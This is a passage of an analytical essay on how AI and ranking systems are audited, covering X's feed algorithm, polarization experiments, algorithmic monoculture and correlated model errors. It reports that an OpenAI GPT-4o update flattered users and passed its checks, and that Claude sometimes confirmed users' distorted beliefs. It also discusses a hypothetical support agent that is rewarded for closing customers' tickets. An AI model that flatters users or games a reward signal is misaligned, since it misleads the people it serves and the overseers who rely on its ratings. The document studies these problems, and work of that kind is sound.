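| 13.5 (2023) | 0.275 | 0.32 | Political |
| 20 (August 2026, if the author also follows Maria) | 0.34 | 0.45 | Political |

In the first row, the bicycle post scores 0.5 × 0.24 + 1 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.19. The ranking reverses once the reply weight passes 9. The 2023 figure comes from *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the standard weights for 2026.

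Maria's interests and the model's predictions are the same in every row. Someone who understood the ranking model completely would still not know which post she sees first, because the weights are in a configuration file outside the model. The formula also has only one term for replies, so a friendly question and an insult count equally.

Auditors can study such a system in several ways, none of which requires reading the ranking model's activations.

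| Kind of audit | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the code and weights | What the system rewards | How people respond |
| Outside comparison | Compare the feed with another selection of posts | What the system amplifies | Which component is responsible |
| Field experiment | Change the feeds of randomly chosen people | How a feed changes those people | Effects that reach everyone |
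| Simulation | Let artificial users interact | How a pattern could arise | Whether it arises that way among people |

### What X's published code revealed

Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023. Arvind Narayanan reviewed it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He considered the ranking weights the most important disclosure. Twitter published them separately from the code because it adjusts them often and stores them elsewhere. To protect users' privacy, it withheld the trained models and the data used to train them. Without those, outsiders could not work out why a particular tweet had reached a particular person.

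The code showed that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan warned that this did not necessarily mean two to four times as many people saw them. A higher score puts a tweet in front of more people, whose reactions change the system's later predictions, so the increase in reach could be well below or above the multiplier. Only the company could run the experiments needed to measure that increase.

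Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined a larger release from September 2025. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through roughly 615,000 lines of code until they found its source or the published material ran out, which happened in 13 places. For instance, all 30 ranking weights had a default value of 0.0 and X kept the real values elsewhere, so the formula as published would have given every post a score of zero.

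Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings that affected only parts of the 2023 system that no longer ran. An auditor who didn't check whether the code still ran could have reported mechanisms that X had abandoned. The explicit boost for subscribers was one of these abandoned mechanisms. The system now passes an author's subscription status to the ranking model as one input among many, and no published number shows whether it raises or lowers a post's score.

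At this point the inside of a model does matter. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that more of the decisions now happen inside neural networks that even the company's engineers do not understand. The ranking model is now a transformer, the type of network behind language models, adapted from X's Grok-1 model (X, 2026). Probes and sparse autoencoders might therefore work on it. But to find out how a subscription affects a post's score, Bekavac and Mayer would score matched posts with the subscription switched on and off. That requires permission to run the model, but not interpreting its activations.

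Interpretability could be more useful for studying the labels that Grok attaches to posts. The 2025 code can remove posts that Grok marks as spam, but the release doesn't define spam. Researchers who examine Grok's activations might discover that a post's politics influence the label. Testers could look for the same bias by comparing the labels of posts that differ only in their politics, but they would have to suspect politics first.

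X withheld its weights again in January 2026, citing security reasons, then published them in August along with its filters and the code that trains and runs the ranking model. An X executive quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* said outsiders could run the ranker themselves. The August release showed what kinds of engagement X rewards in the newer system, which was one of the main questions the 2025 code had left open.

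The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the number of people who have already done so. Many readers misunderstood this almost at once. Because a report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5, they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. As Antipov explains, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If Maria has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 percent chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to its score and the report subtracts about 0.012. The confusion illustrates Ananny and Crawford's point that people can see a system without understanding it.

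Researchers have to ask people whether they are glad to have seen the posts that get replies, because they can't learn this from the weights, even if they read them correctly.

### Comparing the feed with what people say they want

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

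The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68 percent of the newest tweets. The political tweets it chose were also more partisan and more hostile toward the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading the algorithm's choices, participants felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). They did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them.

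Ziv Epstein and colleagues later surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in each user's feeds against the answers, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a person's values than posts that fitted them. The researchers attribute this to people often responding to things they disagree with, which the system treats as a sign that they want more.

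These studies are the best direct evidence that engagement has diverged from what people want, because they compare what each person engages with to what that same person says they want. But what people say they want is also an imperfect proxy. When Milli and colleagues built a timeline from the tweets that users said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility but may have leaned further toward views the users already held.

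Neither comparison identifies which part of the system is responsible. The algorithm might select angrier posts as candidates, or the reply weight might rank them higher afterwards. With the predicted probabilities for each collected tweet, researchers could lower the reply weight, recalculate the order and see how much of the anger disappeared. They may be able to get such data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large platforms when they need it to assess risks to society. Bekavac and Mayer note that the law neither mentions source code nor excludes it, and they suggest requesting the real weights, the experiment history and sample outputs.

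Activations could add to these data by showing whether a ranking model distinguishes posts that Maria would answer warmly from posts that would make her furious. The model may have learned this distinction to predict her replies well. If so, it represents part of the gap between engagement and value, and the system discards that information when it adds everything into a single reply term. That would be the second of the four cases, in which a model represents the gap and nobody looks for it. Milli and Epstein did not have the access needed to check for this. To make the distinction, a platform could also have a language model read the posts, as one of the field experiments did to find hostile content.

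### Changing the feed and measuring the people

Field experiments go beyond comparing feeds and test whether what people see changes them. Academics ran the largest with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first while the rest kept the usual ranking.

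People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. Guess and colleagues found that they saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But their political knowledge and their polarization, both on issues and in their feelings about the other party, did not change measurably.

In a companion study, Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 Facebook users. Political attitudes again did not change. Garcia (2023) concluded in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that the project had shown the limits of trying to reduce polarization by changing news feeds.

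Two later experiments on X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign, run without help from X. A browser extension intercepted each batch of 35 posts before it appeared. A classifier picked out the political posts, and a language model scored them for hostility to the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes. The extension then moved the highest-scoring posts down for some participants and up for others.

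People who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer toward the other political party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in these feelings in the United States. Changing the number of hostile posts people saw did not significantly alter how often they liked or reposted content, so those posts contributed little to either measure.

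The other experiment, by Philine Widmer and colleagues, assigned almost 5,000 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that switching users from the chronological to the ranked feed moved them toward more conservative opinions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, such as crime and immigration. Switching users from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

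This appears to be because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the feed changed back. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that the researchers suspect a similar lasting effect in the Meta results. Almost everyone in the 2020 experiment had already used a ranked feed for years, so three months without it may not have undone its effects.

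There are other ways to reconcile the findings. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and on Facebook the drop in incivility and the rise in untrustworthy content could have had opposite effects on attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of content. The studies also covered different platforms and years. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta was using emergency measures against election misinformation during part of the 2020 study, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one.

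The two experiments on X also don't fully agree. Widmer and colleagues found a shift in opinions but no change in feelings about the other party, while Piccardi and colleagues did find a change in those feelings. Feeds seem able to change people's opinions or feelings a little within weeks, and the result seems to depend on what the feed promotes and what people were used to before. The Meta studies are still good evidence that turning off the ranking for a few months does little to reduce polarization.

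Closer study of the models would have helped answer some of these questions. Meta's rankers evidently held back some untrustworthy content, and studying them might explain how. It would not have shown whether attitudes changed, which researchers could learn only from the participants. Piccardi and colleagues learned how hostile posts affect people without seeing any part of X's ranker. In Widmer's experiment, the algorithm's lasting effect was on which accounts people followed, so even a thorough inspection of the ranker after the switch would have missed it.

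### Effects that an experiment on individuals can miss

All these experiments compare people who live in the same society, so they can't detect an effect that reaches everyone equally. Suppose engagement ranking has raised hostility between parties by 5 points on a 100-point scale. One point comes from what people read in their own feeds. The other 4 come from politicians and newspapers that have learned which messages spread and now write more of them. Those messages also reach people through television, friends and speeches.

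If researchers give 10,000 people a calmer feed, those people still hear the same politicians as everyone else. At best, the experiment will find 1 point of the algorithm's 5-point effect. That result correctly measures the effect of changing those people's feeds, but a reader who takes it as the algorithm's total effect will underestimate the total by four fifths. The experiment's short length adds to the problem, since a party may need several elections to change how it campaigns.

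This objection is easy to abuse, because it can explain away any experiment that finds no effect. Anyone who believes the other four points needs to provide evidence for them. The collective effect could also be smaller than experiments on individuals suggest. If every feed on X became calmer, the angriest users might move to another platform and take their audience with them. A platform could test for some collective effects by changing the feed for whole cities or regions at once, although national politicians would still write for the whole country.

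Researchers could also use a working copy of the ranker to measure the incentive it creates for politicians. They could take a politician's statement, write a polite and a hostile version, and calculate how much higher the hostile one would rank for thousands of users. Whether politicians respond to that incentive depends on campaigns, donors and voters. The ranker does not need to represent their response, because its task is to predict what one viewer will do with one post. The effect on public life would then belong to the third case, where no single model represents the gap.

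### Polarization without a ranking model

A simulation can include the responses that experiments on individuals leave out. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a very simple platform for 500 artificial users. Each user was a copy of the language model GPT-4o mini with a profile drawn from an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow one another. The platform had no ranking model to predict what users would do, but widely reposted messages were more likely to reach strangers.

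In five runs of 10,000 actions each, the platform reproduced three familiar problems. Users mostly followed others who shared their politics, a small minority collected most of the attention, and more partisan users gained more followers and reposts. Larooij and Törnberg trace these patterns to a loop in which users repost what provokes them, reposts bring the author new followers, and the new connections determine what users see next.

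They then tried six remedies, which helped modestly at best. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but gave extreme content a greater advantage. An algorithm that favored posts with appeal across party lines weakened the link between partisanship and attention but concentrated attention on even fewer users.

If real platforms work this way, part of the harm would remain after a company had examined its ranking model and removed every flaw. All 500 users in the simulation ran on the same model, so it allows a direct comparison between the model and the network. A researcher might learn why one user reposted an angry message by reading the model's activations. But the concentration of attention existed only in the network built by thousands of such choices, and anyone could measure it by counting followers.

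But artificial users are weak evidence about real ones. A language model playing a Republican or a Democrat may exaggerate how partisans behave. Its training data also includes a great deal of writing about polarization on social media, so it may reproduce the pattern that the simulation is supposed to explain. Nor do the results rule out harm from ranking algorithms. A ranker could make an existing problem much worse, and Piccardi's experiment shows that the order of posts affects real people.

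To address this doubt, researchers have compared newer simulations with human behavior. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), written partly at Meta, showed real posts from X to 13,835 simulated users over 20 rounds and tested three ways to increase attention to verified news. Moving news to prominent positions worked better than adding more of it or attaching a celebrity's name. The effect of adding news was in the same direction as in a comparable study of people.

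This supports using simulations to choose which changes deserve an expensive human trial. It provides little evidence about Larooij and Törnberg's loop, which develops through thousands of interactions as users gain and lose followers. Testing that loop on real people would require changing how following and reposting work for an entire community, which only a platform's owner can do.

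## Does reliance on a few models widen what one analysis covers?

Thousands of companies may run the same language model, whereas X's ranking model serves a single platform. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same model or on closely similar ones. Monoculture may make the study of one model more broadly useful, which would answer the complaint that a single model is too small a subject. If most companies use one model to answer their customers, a researcher who finds a flaw in it has found a flaw in how most companies answer customers.

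Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a similar point about hiring. When every firm ranks candidates with the same algorithm, its ranking directly determines who gets a job, so discrimination may be easier to detect and eliminate. When each firm has its own algorithm, the outcome also depends on how the rankings combine and which firm hires first. Their argument is about rankings, but it also applies to activations.

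### Three lenders

Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10 percent of them. If the lenders err independently, all three reject only about 0.1 percent of the applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they share a model, they all reject the same 10 percent. In the middle row, the lenders' models make identical decisions on a random half of the applicants and independent decisions on the rest.

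| Lenders' models | Good applicants each lender rejects | Good applicants no lender accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | 10 |
| Identical on half the applicants | 1,000 | 505 |
| Shared | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the lenders share a model, a researcher who studies it can find every good applicant who is unable to borrow, and one correction helps them all. When the models are independent, the researcher has to study all three to find the 10 people who can't borrow from any lender. But each model wrongly rejects 1,000 people in every row, so a researcher who studies one model can't tell how many of them could borrow elsewhere without also knowing which models the other lenders use.

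The example assumes that lenders accept everyone above a fixed score. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, sharing an algorithm leaves no more people unemployed than using different ones. The runner-up at one firm may be the best candidate left for the next. Lending fits the assumption better than hiring does, as long as lenders have enough money for everyone who qualifies.

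### A better algorithm and worse decisions

A shared algorithm can also do harm even when it is more accurate than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rely on its own staff, who rank the candidates independently of the other firm, or on a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

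A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. One candidate is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. A firm's staff rank her first 50 percent of the time, and the algorithm ranks her first 70 percent of the time. Whenever the staff or the algorithm don't rank her first, they rank her near the bottom. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival relies on its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
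|---|---|---|
| Firm relies on its staff | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35 percent chance of hiring her, down from 37.5 percent when both relied on their staff. Her chance of getting a job falls from 75 to 70 percent, because she is judged once by the shared algorithm instead of twice by independent teams.

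Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either must on average be better than the second choice in the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. Some, but not all, standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions. The loss may also be small. In one of their examples it is about 4 percent, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

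Even a small loss of this kind weakens the argument that studying one model is enough. A researcher who compared the algorithm with either firm's staff would correctly conclude that the algorithm is better. Reading its internals might reveal which candidates it overlooks, but the loss comes from the second firm overlooking them too. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many different algorithms into one, which could recover the lost information, though they doubt this is practical.

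### How concentrated AI use is

Spending on AI is highly concentrated. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports on American businesses that use Ramp, an expense-management company. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of them paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI. Only 56.8 percent paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent, or about half of those that paid for AI, paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Four lines of models from these two companies (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5 percent of spending.

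Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what companies spend on direct access to models, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but the Ramp data also show Anthropic ahead. Open-source models, which anyone can download and inspect, account for 4 percent of spending but 19 percent of use.

These figures are an imperfect guide to how many people one flaw could affect. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and even an expensive coding agent may make no decisions about customers. Customer service's share grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Kharazian thinks customer service is likely to use cheaper, faster models, so a study of the most capable model might not apply to the support company's agent.

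The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), adds that the Ramp data leave out free tools and AI built into other software. Two lenders could therefore buy different credit-scoring products without knowing that both run on the same model. BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* warns that widespread use of similar models could make markets move together, and that financial authorities also have little data on who uses AI.

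Concentration also determines who can do the analysis. Outsiders can prompt Claude or GPT models but generally can't read the models' activations, so only the seller can fully inspect most of the models that businesses pay for. Outside researchers could study an open model, but what they learn will apply to closed models only if different models have similar flaws.

### How alike different models are

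In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and two related Llama models agreed 97 percent of the time. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when different companies made them. Buying from several suppliers may therefore protect a market less as models improve.

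Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview, and if they all used the same model, 75 percent would get none. When each firm picked one of 20 language models at random, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but the result is far from both extremes, as in the middle row of the lender example.

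Models may also choose the same wrong answers because some questions are hard for all models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added the difficulty of each question and answer to the baseline, and the excess agreement mostly disappeared or even became slightly negative. But their result also depended on which models they compared. When they examined OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, because any question that all of them got wrong was counted as difficult. The correlation reappeared once they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models are nearly independent or so alike that the method can't detect the similarity.

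Why every lender's model rejects the same applicant matters a great deal to an interpretability researcher, though it makes no difference to the applicant. Two models can fail on the same hard case through different internal computations, and finding the cause in one would then help little in explaining the other.

Different models also tend to give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models open-ended prompts and scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. For pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the same model answered a prompt 50 times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

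Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so the shared prompt does not explain all of the resemblance. In the reanalysis, 15 newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the metaphors compared it to a river. But there is no matched sample of human answers to show how much variety to expect, and changing the prompt made the models' answers more varied.

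Resemblance can also be superficial. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that AI coding assistants have made programs in data-science contests more uniform in style, for example by starting random number generators with 42. The contestants' approaches to the problems remained diverse.

Features that recur in two models would be the most direct evidence that an analysis of one applies to the other. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a method that translates the activations of different models into a common format and trains one sparse autoencoder on them. The autoencoder was trained on Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models, and left 13 to 15 percent of the variation in their translated activations unexplained. It left slightly less unexplained, 11 percent, for OLMo, a model it was not trained on.

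The researchers then compared the texts that most strongly activated each of 590 features in different models. The median overlap, which is the number of texts on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.569. Two lists of 100 texts with that overlap share about 73. This is encouraging, but the 590 features were candidates from a dictionary of 32,768, and the translation step may make the models look more alike. Crosscoders have also found features that one model has and another lacks, such as Qwen's feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party.

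Models that make similar errors can also miss each other's mistakes when they help with auditing. Kim and colleagues used language models to grade other models' answers and found that a grader often marked a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same one. Researchers who use one model to label another's features could likewise miss a flaw that both models share.

### Identical weights, different behavior

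Two companies that use the same model may still get different behavior from it. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) studied agents that all ran on one Qwen3 model and traded cryptocurrencies with real money. Their users chose different settings and strategies, and the agents held different investments. In 92.9 percent of trades, other agents were on the opposite side of the market for the same currency within the same five minutes. Someone who knew only the weights could not have predicted which agents would buy and which would sell. But the agents also followed one another into popular currencies, and the researchers think the shared model and similar prompts probably strengthened this tendency.

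Similarly, a sentence about profitability was enough to change the prices the GPT-4 pricing agents charged. If the support company tells its agent to close silent customers' tickets and a rival tells the same model to call those customers, studying the weights will show that the model can do both. The researcher also needs to know each company's instructions and whether its agent can look up payments or make calls.

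Further training can make copies diverge more permanently. El and Zou's Llama model became more truthful when trained to win a social media audience but not when trained to sell, so copies may change in different directions. A developer that removes a flaw before selling the model could help thousands of companies, because the flaw may otherwise survive in every copy. But a flaw that comes from one company's closure reward exists only in that company's copy.

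### Harm from copies that act alike

Monoculture can do harm even if each copy of a model behaves acceptably by itself. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) demonstrates this with groups of nine agents. Each group had eight jobs to complete and did better when its members did not all make the same choice. Every agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. Across all the groups, the set of prompts was the same in both conditions, so only the way they were grouped differed.

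| Model | Numbers within a group | Agents that chose option A | Groups that finished all eight jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Same | 160 of 216 | 0 of 24 |
| Sol | Different | 158 of 216 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemini | Same | 142 of 216 | 1 of 24 |
| Gemini | Different | 144 of 216 | 13 of 24 |

The agents made almost the same choices overall, so a researcher who studied them one at a time would have found hardly any difference. The difference was in whether the members of a group made the same choice at the same time.

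A formula in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) shows why this matters more as the number of agents grows. Suppose *N* agents each take some action with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. The variance, which measures how widely the total number of actions varies, is

variance = *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ]

Suppose 1,000 funds each have an agent that sells the fund's shares on 10 percent of days. On an average day, 100 funds sell. If the agents decide independently, the number typically differs from 100 by about 9.5. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions is only 0.1, the variance is about 100 times as large, and the typical difference rises to about 95. Each agent still sells on 10 percent of days, but on some days several hundred funds sell at once.

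To estimate such a correlation, researchers have to compare agents with one another. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) does this for trading agents by predicting each agent's actions from market conditions and checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. If they are, adding more agents doesn't cancel the errors out.

Copies of a model can also influence one another. In the experiments in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents that judged a set of options independently produced nearly the same overall result every time. When the agents could influence one another, the result became much less predictable for every model, because a few early choices could sway later ones. Someone who had tested only isolated agents would have expected stable results.

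Researchers could discover much of this without reading activations, by running many copies of one model together on realistic inputs. They would still be studying a single model, but they would be looking at how its copies behave in a group. Interpretability might then help explain why the copies respond alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that agents built from one model crowded onto one road after a shared traffic warning, even though switching would have been better. Researchers might learn from activations how the model interpreted the warning, but the congestion would still depend on how many drivers used the model.

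### How far one finding reaches

The monoculture argument is strongest for harm that each copy of a model does on its own to the person it deals with. Suppose a developer's researchers find that its model represents silent customers as satisfied. The invented figures below show how many of 1,000 companies with AI support agents this finding might cover.

| Condition | Companies remaining |
|---|---|
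| The company has an AI support agent | 1,000 |
| It buys from this developer | 450 |
| It uses this model and not a cheaper or older one | 300 |
| Its instructions and further training leave the flaw in place | 200 |
| It lets the agent close tickets without checking | 150 |

One analysis would cover 150 companies, while an audit of the support company would cover only that one. The developer could correct the model once and help the customers of all 150. But the developer could not estimate that number from the weights, because every row after the first depends on what the companies do. The finding might also apply to some of the other 850 companies if their models share the flaw, but somebody would have to check whether they do.

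The argument fails when the harm depends on how many copies act at once. If all 150 companies close their telephone lines because the number of open tickets has fallen, some customers will have nobody left to call. Each company may have assumed that its customers could go elsewhere. The model that closes the tickets has no information about the other 149 companies' decisions.

Monoculture also spreads the effects of a poor analysis. If the developer's researchers had examined the model and missed the flaw, all 150 companies could have relied on the same mistaken assurance.

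## Do firms and governments act on what they learn?

Suppose instead that the developer's researchers find the flaw and warn all 150 companies that their agents treat silent customers as satisfied. The warning helps customers only if the companies spend money to act on it, for example by phoning customers back or changing the reward. Companies that carry on as before are in the fourth case, in which people know about the problem and do not act.

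### A flattering update that passed its checks

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are an often useful proxy for how much an answer helped, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. A shorter account from the same week,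 OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The company had several kinds of evidence before the release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including math, coding and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
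| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to withhold the update. It released the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and it later called this the wrong decision. Such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to earn. The same training that made the model worse could therefore have made the trial results look good.

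By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

### What an internal reading would have added

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have caught the problem. If it had shown that a feature for flattery had grown stronger since the previous version, the testers could have connected their vague unease to something specific and written prompts to check it. Managers might have taken the results more seriously than a feeling.

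But OpenAI could probably have found the problem without looking inside the model. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for model behavior already discouraged it. Staff could have described foolish plans to both versions and compared the replies. Managers would also have had to weigh an internal reading against the user trial. Even if the reading showed that the model had become more agreeable, they could have concluded that users wanted that.

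OpenAI acted quickly once the model was in wide use, but this was easier because the flaw was visible in ordinary conversations and an earlier version was ready to replace the model. A support company that has closed its telephone lines has no such system to return to.

The most relevant change OpenAI promised was to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment and the user trials looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. OpenAI made the promise within a week of the rollback, so its account can't show whether the company kept it when a delay would have been expensive.

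### Conversations that people rate highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar problem with user ratings at Anthropic. The study analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between December 12 and 19, 2025. Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also worked on it.

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic growth above conservation, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. Transcripts seldom show what people value, so the researchers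 mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads to one of these outcomes.

They did this without reading any activations. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe".

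| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable | About 0.3% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind. The rates also varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

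When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them, seldom by inventing facts. Some users treated technical glitches or coincidences as proof of a conspiracy, and Claude confirmed their belief. Others sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

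The researchers looked for a trend in conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around that time, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to any model. Different kinds of users may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

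People gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model, which scores answers during training, sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. A company that trains on such scores may therefore reward the harm, but its ratings may fall if it stops. Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings could also reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, in which case it is less clear that a company should override the ratings.

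If activations showed that Claude represented a user's belief as delusional while confirming it, developers would know that the problem was a willingness to please rather than a lack of knowledge. But they already have enough evidence from the transcripts to distrust the ratings.

### When a warning is worth acting on

Whether a company acts on a warning depends on who bears the loss as well as on how strong the evidence is. Suppose the support company would have to spend $2 million a year to stop its agent from giving up on customers. If the warning is right, the problem costs the company $1.5 million a year in lost business and costs its customers $10 million in total, or $100 for each of 100,000 customers. Managers first think there is a 30 percent chance that the warning is right, and an interpretability study raises their estimate to 95 percent. The table shows the company's expected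 loss if it does nothing.

| Share of customers' losses the company must pay | Before the study | After the study | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.45 million | $1.43 million | None, since the fix costs more either way |
| Half | $1.95 million | $6.18 million | The company now fixes the agent |
| All | $3.45 million | $10.93 million | None, since the company would fix it anyway |

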